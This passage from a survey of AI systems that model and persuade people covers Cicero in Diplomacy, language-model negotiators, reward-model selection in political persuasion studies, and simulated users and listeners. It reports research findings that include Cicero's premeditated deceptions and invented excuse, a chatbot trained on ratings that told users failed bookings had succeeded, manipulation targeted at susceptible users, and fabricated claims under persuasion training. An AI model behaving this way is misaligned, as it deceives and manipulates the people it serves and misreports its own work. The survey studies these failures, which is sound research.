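This is the most probable move under the rule derived above. Cicero used a smaller λ here than in its predictions of other players, so that it could depart from typical human play when typical play was poor. The language model then wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned move and the move it was trying to get from the other player. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or were likely to weaken Cicero's position.

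In one example, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England's fleet would withdraw, and it withdrew its own. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agreed on the condition that France leave two territories, and Cicero moved its fleet away but kept the territories defended.

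Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Planning against a learned model of people can therefore succeed with real people, at least when the planner stays close to human play.

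The score does not show how well Cicero predicted the effect of its own messages. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games with different kinds of messages. The most helpful kind added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

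They then ran 24 games with people, and Cicero won 20. Yet only 10.9% of its attempts to change a person's planned move succeeded, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade one another. These players knew that a program was taking part and often worked out which player it was, so some may have resisted it for that reason. Cicero also predicted only how a message might affect moves in the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

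### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. They used games in which players appeared truthful to train the part that links messages to plans, and Cicero based its messages on the move it intended to make that turn. The forum post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* calls Cicero honest in the sense that the dialogue model always tries to communicate the actual strategy.

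*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples from the game transcripts. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the arrangement with Germany first. In another game, Cicero explained its absence during a ten-minute outage by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

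Cicero's design made such cases possible. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a sincere statement could be false by the end of the turn. Its stated intentions for later turns came from a model that imitated human players, so its long-term promises were not based on a plan. The filter that protected Cicero's position could also block a message revealing an attack. Noam Brown, one of its developers, acknowledged that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information", according to Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*.

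Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often players broke their word. Their software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the method could not detect a false offer of alliance, so it might have missed the North Sea deception. Human players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people, but they were very poor at recognising lies.

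Much of the dispute is about what counts as deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically creating false beliefs to pursue some goal other than the truth, which does not require an intention to lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classifies Cicero by what its messages led people to accept, regardless of its designers' aims. Calling Cicero "largely honest" is fair if it means that Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than human players did, but it is not evidence that a planner trained on truthful messages will avoid deceiving people when deception helps it win.

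### Language models that bargain with people or for them

Many newer bargaining agents are general-purpose foundation models with no separate model for predicting people. Any expectation of what the other side will accept is implicit in the text they generate. Researchers can compare Cicero's forecasts with what players did, but they usually have to judge the newer agents by their results.

*PieArena* (2026) had students on a negotiation course bargain with a language-model agent in two business cases. In one case, with the students as sellers and the agent as buyer, 92.1% of 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. Before the other case, students were taught to negotiate over several issues at once, to test whether such training would let people outperform the agent. The high agreement rate in the first case suggests that, unlike the 2017 software, the agent rarely drove people away, though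 students doing a class exercise may be more willing to settle than online workers. The agreement rate does not measure which side got the better terms.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which calculate explicit probabilities, and examined how fairness norms affect human bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people bargained with one another in a similar game, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. They could use a language model as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that made offers for them. The delegate had an advantage, and the study examines how much of it arose because people altered or rejected the AI's proposals in the other two arrangements. Such an advantage does not necessarily mean that the model predicts people well, because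 an offer that benefits both sides can succeed without an accurate forecast of the reply.

Larger studies often include no human negotiators. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models played both buyer and seller in 9,840 supply negotiations, where the buyer had private information about demand. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. The level of patience specified in an agent's instructions affected the division of the gains more than anything else the study varied. The high agreement rate is weak evidence of what people would do. In *Deal or No Deal?*, the model that bargained hardest reached far more deals with its simulated partner than with people.

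Negotiating agents can fail even when every counterpart is software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) trained a negotiator by reinforcement learning in one-to-one talks. Once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand, the negotiator matched with far fewer partners. A version trained among rivals avoided that problem but failed because some of its inputs took different values in use than in training. Both failures are examples of distribution shift, and a test with only two negotiators would not have revealed the second.

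*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends treating negotiations between AI agents as evidence about human negotiation but not as a substitute for it. Researchers could keep an agent's personality the same and vary whether its counterpart is a person or another AI. They could then use a small number of human negotiations to correct the results of a much larger simulated set. They would need this correction most for tactics such as repeating a demand, which a person may not tolerate even if a simulated partner does.

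An agent that bargains on somebody's behalf also has to predict what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in an office marketplace for a week. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that they completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human input during the negotiations. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers represented by the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers represented by it paid $2.45 less. Participants with the weaker model, Haiku, did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The employees saw only the deals their agents had made, so they had little basis for judging whether a better one had been available.

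## Choosing replies by how much they are predicted to persuade

A system that tries to change people's minds can choose among draft messages as the bargaining software did, but by predicted shift in opinion instead of predicted points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Their three experiments used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and had 76,977 participants in the UK (42,357 individuals, since some took part more than once).

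Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing that aim. A control group talked with a model about a nonpolitical topic, such as dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

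### The selection loop

The human predictor was a *reward model*, a model trained to predict a score. Here the score was how far the conversation would have moved the participant's opinion by its end. Hackenburg and colleagues made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a foundation model, on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at every turn, so that the model learned to predict this score after one exchange, after two, and so on. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which helped to stop it from fitting quirks of the training data.

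In the second experiment, a language model drafted 12 possible replies each time the participant wrote something. In the third it drafted 20. The system then sent the draft *u* with the highest

r(c, u)

where *c* is the conversation so far and r is the reward model's forecast. This one number replaces the whole sum in the planning rule, because the reward model predicts the average result directly instead of listing the person's possible responses. All the drafts followed a single persuasion strategy, such as storytelling or presenting evidence, which the experiment had assigned at random. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among strategies as well would persuade people more.

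### Effects on real people

The table shows how selection changed the results compared with sending an unselected reply. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Models | Drafts per turn | Persuasion, in points | Checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, second experiment | 12 | +2.32\* | +1.15\* | −2.22\* |
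| Developer-trained models, second experiment | 12 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −1.20 |
| Developer-trained models, third experiment | 20 | +0.80\* | +0.32 | −0.30 |

The open models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, which Hackenburg and colleagues had tuned for ordinary conversation. Their persuasive effect without selection was 7.3 points, so selection raised it by almost a third. Selection raised the effect of the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Behaviour cloning, which meant fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, added only 0.26 points, which was not significant.

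The developer-trained models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, had already been tuned extensively by their developers. They were among the most advanced models of early 2025 but are now well behind. Selection added an average of 0.63 points across the two experiments, on top of an effect of 9.8 points. The second experiment was much smaller for these models, and its margin of error includes the gain found in the third, so the two results do not conflict. They also do not show that 20 drafts work better than 12.

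Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developer-trained models wrote more uniform drafts, which left the reward model less to choose between. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If the predicted and true effects of the drafts both follow normal distributions, the expected gain at one turn is

ρ × σ × m

Here ρ is the correlation between predicted and true effects, σ is the standard deviation of the true effects among the drafts, and *m* is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are drafts. For 12 drafts *m* is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87, so going from 12 to 20 increases the gain by about 15%. Halving σ halves the gain. If all the drafts are equally persuasive, like the ten equally good merges in the first section, choosing among them gains nothing even with a perfect predictor.

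The gain with real people shows that the reward model could rank replies usefully. The chosen replies may still have been less persuasive than the model predicted, and the optimiser's curse is a reason to expect that they were.

### Why the gain carried over to people

Heavy optimisation had not produced a similar gain when the bargaining software dealt with people. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model had the advantage of being trained on how people respond to language models that are trying to persuade them, while the bargaining predictor had learned only from people talking to each other. The later participants also came from the same recruitment site as those in the training data and discussed many of the same issues, so there was little distribution shift.

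Picking from a small set of drafts also limits how unusual the system's behaviour can get. With 12 drafts, selection can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely, however highly the reward model scores it, so a reply that the model would write once in 1,000 attempts reaches the participant at most 12 times in 1,000. This limit works somewhat like the anchor that kept *Diplomacy* agents close to human play. Reinforcement learning can move behaviour much further, because each round of training builds on the changes from the last. The experiment did not test either explanation.

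Using a homogenised human model would have reduced persuasion only slightly in this task. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the systems personal details, including the participant's initial opinion and, in the later experiments, age and party. This personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. They take this as support for theories that different people respond to a message in broadly similar ways. However, the comparison understates what a system can learn about somebody, because even the unpersonalised reward model read everything the participant had written in the conversation.

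### What selection did to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, the ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Reward-model selection clearly reduced accuracy only in the open models, where the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Accuracy also fell in the developer-trained models in the second and third experiments, but neither fall was statistically significant. The second experiment is too imprecise to exclude a drop of about 3 points in these models, but the third makes a drop of much more than 1 point unlikely. In the third experiment, selection made the models more persuasive with little or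 no loss of accuracy.

This result is weaker than the study's general conclusion that methods which raised persuasion also systematically lowered accuracy. Beckwith describes a "persuasion-accuracy tradeoff" in the news release *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*. The subtitle of Argyle's commentary in the same issue of *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), refers to "an extensive threat of misinformation". The study's largest drops in accuracy had other causes. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's own further training.

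False claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up evidence instead of just telling it to use evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. They argue that the number of claims matters more, and across strategies each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims that selection added in the open models would explain only about 0.35 points of their 2.32-point gain in persuasion, so the reward model was probably selecting for other qualities too.

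### A useful prediction of the wrong quantity

The planner did badly in the driving and bargaining cases because its predictor was wrong about people. Here the predictor was useful, and choosing replies with it did increase persuasion. Any harm came from effects that the score didn't measure.

Suppose one draft has a predicted effect of 2.0 points and contains only true claims, while another has a predicted effect of 2.1 and contains one false claim. The system sends the second. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the second draft may well be the more persuasive one. What has to change is the utility, for example to

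r(c, u) − λ × f(u)

where f(u) is the expected number of false claims in the draft and λ is the penalty for each. With λ = 0.5, the second draft scores 1.6 and the system sends the first. Designers would then need a fact-checker that works during the conversation, and the planner would have a reason to find claims that it wrongly passes.

Besides accuracy, the score leaves out whether a change of opinion lasts and whether people would approve of how the system changed their minds. The reward model learned from opinions that people reported immediately after talking to a model, but its users might care about lasting change. In the first experiment, which did not select among replies, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

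### Learning to treat susceptible users differently

An earlier study used training instead of selection, with users' approval as the score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what a chatbot would learn from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their chatbot was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small foundation model that is now old. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, training made the chatbot more likely to write the sort of reply that had earned especially good ratings and less likely to write the sort that had earned especially bad ones.

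Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The chatbot had correctly learned which reply users would approve of, but they approved only because they did not know that the booking had failed.

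Williams and colleagues simulated two groups of users in a setting modelled on therapy. Only the susceptible group gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. Their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background information did not mention gullibility.

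Such a small share is enough because the chatbot can treat the groups differently. Suppose 2% of users approve only of harmful replies and 98% approve only of proper ones. Sending everyone proper replies gets 98% approval, sending everyone harmful replies gets 2%, and sending harmful replies only to the susceptible users and proper replies to the rest gets 100%. If the susceptible share is smaller, targeting adds less approval and is probably harder to learn in training, but it still gets the most approval as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart.

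This is compatible with the small effect of personalisation in the political experiments. Targeting helps when people respond in opposite ways to the same reply, as Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to do. Participants in the political experiments responded much more alike.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which could have given its developers false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem, since when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse on them than it had before training.

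The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder for a filter or a user to recognise as manipulation.

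Williams and colleagues used simulated users rather than real ones, citing cost and ethics. Their study therefore shows what this kind of training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. They argue that a small minority is plausible, and in their simulations 2% was enough for the model to learn harmful behaviour.

### Later tests

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small foundation models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with a simulated listener's change of belief as the only reward. With a stubborn listener, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. In one set of test conversations, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps.

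In the political experiments, selecting among 12 drafts produced a far smaller change. The heavier optimisation may explain part of the difference, but so may the use of simulated listeners, which can misjudge what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive to people, so some of the fabrication may have exploited the simulated listeners' errors instead of making the models more persuasive to humans.

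In most tests with real users, researchers have given the system a hidden objective instead of letting it learn one from feedback. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the chatbots were not told which tactics to use. Another experiment found short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday requests for advice. These results make the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations more plausible, but neither experiment tested whether training on real users' ratings would teach a chatbot to single out susceptible users.

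## Language models standing in for the person being persuaded

The reward model in the political experiments was trained on more than 50,000 conversations with real people. Few developers can collect that much data, so many instead train the persuader on a user simulator, a language model that plays the listener. This training prepares the persuader for real people only if they change their minds for the same reasons as the simulated listener.

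### Training a persuader on a simulated listener

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method of this kind called PROBE-RPO. The persuader is Qwen3-4B and the listener is the larger Qwen3-14B, both small foundation models. The listener's prompt gives it a character, hidden from the persuader, with reasons to resist. In one scenario, the persuader plays a hospital's chief medical officer, who has to convince the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol that the latter helped pioneer. The persuader is not told that the head of critical care fears the change will reopen a review of two past complications.

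The persuader earns 3 points if the listener accepts and 1 if the listener accepts conditionally. The persuader loses 1 point if the conversation ends undecided and 3 if the listener refuses. Another copy of the larger model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the persuader's strategy.

A single score at the end gives little information about which messages helped, so PROBE-RPO also measures the listener's attitude after every reply. It copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question, reads off the probability that the listener would give each answer, and discards the copy. The three questions are whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. Each question scores P(yes) − P(no), which runs from −1 to 1. If Bₜ is the average of the three scores after turn *t*, the reward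 for that turn is

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

In one conversation, a lab manager wanted a senior researcher to repeat an experiment before publishing it. Proposing a concrete 30-day plan raised the average from −0.98 to 0.45, which earned a reward of about 0.72. Training maximises the final score plus λ times the sum of these rewards, with λ set to 0.5.

In 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% before training and 35.8% after training without the turn-by-turn rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without special training, reached 25.8%.

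Liu and colleagues tested the persuader on two other language models in 60 of the scenarios, but not on people. It won full acceptance 75.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 51.7% with the listener it had trained on. It beat the other persuaders with all three listeners, so it had not just learned one model's quirks, but it may have learned quirks that language models share.

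The listener's rules also helped. In their prompts, the listener is told to end the conversation if the persuader keeps repeating itself, and the persuader is advised to ask about concerns first and never repeat a point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that success partly measures how well a persuader follows this advice.

The turn-by-turn rewards could mislead training even within the simulation. With λ doubled to 1, the best version left the listener with an equally favourable attitude on average, but the listener fully accepted only 30.0% of the time. The move most strongly associated with acceptance, spelling out who would do what and when, had the worst association with the turn-by-turn reward. Open questions had the best association with that reward but no clear link to acceptance.

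### What changes a person's mind and what changes a model's

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares language models with people who had read the same arguments. The arguments come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their view. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight foundation models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

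Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had succeeded, so a model guessing at random would agree with the posters half the time, however often it predicted success. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which is conventionally called slight agreement. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters on only about 59% of replies.

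The models also differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, instead of playing the poster, it predicted that the poster would accept only about 20%. A persuader could therefore appear very effective or very ineffective depending on how the listener's prompt is worded.

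The test was hard partly for reasons unrelated to the models. They had no information about the poster beyond the post, and some replies that counted as failures may have persuaded the poster after further discussion. Chen and colleagues do not report how well other people could guess the poster's verdict, so it is unclear how high kappa could have been.

Random noise like this would weaken the link between a reply's features and its success, but it would not normally reverse the link, and the link for novelty did reverse. The table shows odds ratios for some of the features. A ratio of 1.15 means the odds of success are 15% higher for each step up in the feature, and a ratio below 1 means they are lower. An asterisk marks a statistically significant association.

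| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46\* | 1.36\* |
| Links to other sites | 1.16\* | 1.11\* |
| Novelty (words not in the original post) | 1.15\* | 0.91\* |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07\* | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90\* |

Suppose a planner has two drafts for persuading someone who wants to ban cars from city centres. One answers the person's points in their own terms. The other raises something they had not mentioned, such as how disabled residents would get around, and is one step higher in novelty but otherwise similar. If the first draft has a 50% chance of success, the second has a 1.15 / 2.15 = 53% chance with people and a 0.91 / 1.91 = 48% chance with the models. A planner that relies on the models will send the first draft, even though the second is more likely to persuade a person. The loss is small for a single choice,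 but a planner that searches through many drafts will keep moving towards replies that echo the person's own words.

The same planner would make little use of purely emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the poster's view 41.7% of the time, but the models accepted them only 24.3% of the time. These figures are rough because such replies made up 1% of the total. The models also gave too much weight to credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources, when a reply combined it with other appeals. The planner would still be right about the strongest features, since longer replies and replies with links succeeded more often with both people and models.

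All these figures are conditional predictions, because they describe replies that people chose to write. The people who raised new points may have had better arguments, so a planner that adds unfamiliar words to a weak argument may gain nothing.

### Why a second model is a poor check

The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190, for GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to 0.548, for GLM-4.7 and Qwen2.5-72B. The highest kappa between a model and the posters was 0.178.

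Accuracy cannot explain this much agreement. Suppose two models each match the poster 58.9% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.589² + 0.411² = 0.516

That is a kappa of only about 0.03. The much higher figures mean that the models were responding to the same things in the replies, and that these were often not what had changed the posters' minds.

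This weakens the evidence from PROBE-RPO's tests with other listeners. If GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 share the training listener's mistakes about people, a persuader that exploits those mistakes will do well with all three. Systems built on different models could also fail with people in the same way.

### Tracking belief after every message

Most persuasion studies measure belief only before and after a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) also asked people to rate their agreement after every message from the persuader, GPT-5.

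Among 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid, researchers found two patterns. In one group of 44, belief had changed by an average of only 0.04 by the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 changed by an average of 0.44, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average over everyone is about 0.23, which describes neither group well. If a language model simulated every listener as changing by that much, a planner relying on it would miss that some people barely change their minds and that others reach their peak early. However, the researchers chose the number of groups, and they note that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

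They then built a simulated listener around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs with probabilities attached. The belief that short videos reduce attention span, for instance, makes it more likely that the listener thinks social media are making people stupid. A foundation model, GPT-5.4 mini, splits each message into separate arguments and rates which beliefs each one bears on and how strongly. For an argument in the persuader's favour, the program updates the odds of a belief that it supports by

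new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u)

where *f* is the argument's force for this listener and *u*, between 0 and 1, is how clearly it favours the persuader's side. With f = 0.3 and u = 0.8, a belief at 50% rises to 1.24 / 2.24 = 55%. The language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. The network's links and starting probabilities also came from language models, so it was not fitted to the human conversations.

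Moore and colleagues compared this listener with a plain language model and with one whose prompt also listed the related beliefs. In one test, the persuader only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The second column of figures shows how much further this trivial persuader moved each listener than GPT-5 did.

| Listener | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Extra movement with the trivial persuader | Trivial persuader's rank among six |
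|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 64.7 | +0.076 | 2nd |
| Language model with related beliefs | 64.2 | +0.098 | 1st |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | −0.069 | 6th |
| Real people | 80.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5.4, a language model, judged human-likeness from transcripts and belief ratings, and scored the network slightly above real people, though the difference was not significant. Language models share mistakes about what persuades people, so they may also share them about how a persuaded person responds.

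The two simulators differed much less when compared with real people's beliefs. Moore and colleagues started each simulator with a particular person's beliefs and measured how far its later beliefs were from those of a person who had started out similarly. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the plain model. They regard this as a pilot result, based on a single proposition.

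### When the ranking depends on the listener

The trivial persuader, which repeats a sentence, competed against GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It beat four of the five when the plain model was the listener. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain model's belief by less than 0.01, while repetition moved it by 0.89. A developer who used this listener to choose a persuader could end up with one that makes no arguments. This would be predictor exploitation through selection, without any training.

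Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the network than with either of the other listeners. No people talked to all six persuaders, so the study does not establish which ranking is correct. The network's weak response to repetition is plausible, but it partly follows from the design, because a bare assertion contains little of the logic, emotion or authority that gives an argument force.

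Some developers check their simulated listeners against people. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had five people describe themselves and then debate with a language model acting as persuader, producing 50 conversations. The same model also debated with simulated people based on those descriptions. A judge model rated the persuasive effect at 4.94 out of 9 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.45. Han and colleagues take this as support for using simulated people in place of real ones.

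The similar averages suggest the simulation was about as easy to persuade as the participants. But a correlation of 0.45 means the simulated ratings account for only about a fifth of the variation in how the real conversations ranked. A planner choosing a reply for a particular person needs to predict that variation. The study also tested only one persuader on people, so it could not test whether a ranking of persuaders from the simulation would hold for people.

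Another approach is to train persuaders with a range of listeners, much as the cooking agents trained with varied partners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes persuaders that practised on listeners with different ways of weighing evidence. In new cases, these persuaders changed listeners' beliefs more than persuaders trained only on ideal Bayesian reasoners did, although this test did not involve people either. The paper does compare its simulation method with historical verdicts from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often when their prompts were based on numbers fitted to the judges' past verdicts than when their prompts described a character.

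### Failing with a bot and succeeding with people

A simulated listener can also be harder to persuade than people are. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, in a game where a persuader argues for one of three policy proposals. The listener starts with only some of the facts about the proposals. It would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular facts, but a different one if it learned all the facts. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and values before deciding what to reveal. Revealing facts at random works at most 7.5% of the time.

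The first listener was a bot that followed fixed rules and used GPT-4o only to classify the persuader's messages. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. When persuaders had to discover what the bot knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 6% of games and humans in 29%.

People then replaced the bot as the target of persuasion. When they played using assigned values, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. When they followed their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. Neither difference was significant, but o3 had been far behind the human persuaders when the target was the bot.

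Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the games with assigned values, o3's messages persuaded the people who read them 51% of the time but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. The people's choices compared well with the bot's. Across all the games with assigned values, including those where the persuader knew the listener's values, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good choice on the available information 20% of the time, and a better one 19% of the time.

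One reason for the difference is that the bot kept its original choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People also volunteered information that the bot gave only when asked. This helped o3, which asked people very few questions. When o3 was told from the start what the bot knew and valued, it succeeded in 65% of games even with the bot.

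The human samples are small, with 43 games for o3 in the first comparison and 23 in the second. Someone choosing at random among three proposals would pick the persuader's a third of the time, so o3's 43% is not clearly better than chance. Still, a developer who had tested o3 only on the bot would have expected it to fail with nearly everyone.

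## Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers also use simulated people to train assistants for everyday work, such as changing a flight booking or drafting a blog post. A user wants the assistant to succeed, unlike a listener who resists persuasion. The usual fault of simulated users is that they make the assistant's job too easy.

### The user as the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, its environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. As Suh and colleagues point out, an assistant's environment is the user. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and the next state includes the user's answer. If *oₜ* is the conversation up to the user's message *t*, and *aₜ* is the assistant's reply, then

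oₜ₊₁ = (oₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁)

where the simulator draws the user's next message, *uₜ₊₁*, from p(u | oₜ, aₜ, z). Here *z* is what the user wants. The simulator has it in its prompt, but the assistant has to work it out from the messages. The simulator is therefore the human predictor, and training makes the assistant better at earning reward from the people it simulates.

The reward can come from language models that grade the conversation, as in Suh and colleagues' study, or from a check on the result. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for jobs such as booking business travel. A simulated customer makes a request in everyday language. The agent can reply or change a database, which rejects changes that break company policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct version, and the agent succeeds only if the two match.

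Zeng and colleagues also measure progress along the way. If *g₀* is the number of differences from the correct database at the start and *gₜ* the number after turn *t*, progress is

Pₜ = 1 − min(gₜ, g₀) / g₀

If the customer's request requires four new records, each correct one adds 0.25. Training penalises steps that reduce progress or break a rule, even in conversations that end well.

An agent cannot pass this check by sounding helpful, but the check's results often differ from customers' own judgements. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play customers in a test with a similar check. These people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and rated a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They may have been wrong in some cases, because a customer cannot see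 the database. Other disagreements may come from errors that auditors have found in the test itself.

### An agent that learns one simulator's habits

Even with a database check, an agent can come to depend on how one simulator behaves. Zeng and colleagues tested for this by changing the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are. If a word has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

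pᵢ^(1/T)

Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.1, the first word's probability becomes 0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) = 98.3%. The simulator then gives nearly the same answer each time it is given the same conversation, much like the partner in the cooking game that always made the most likely move.

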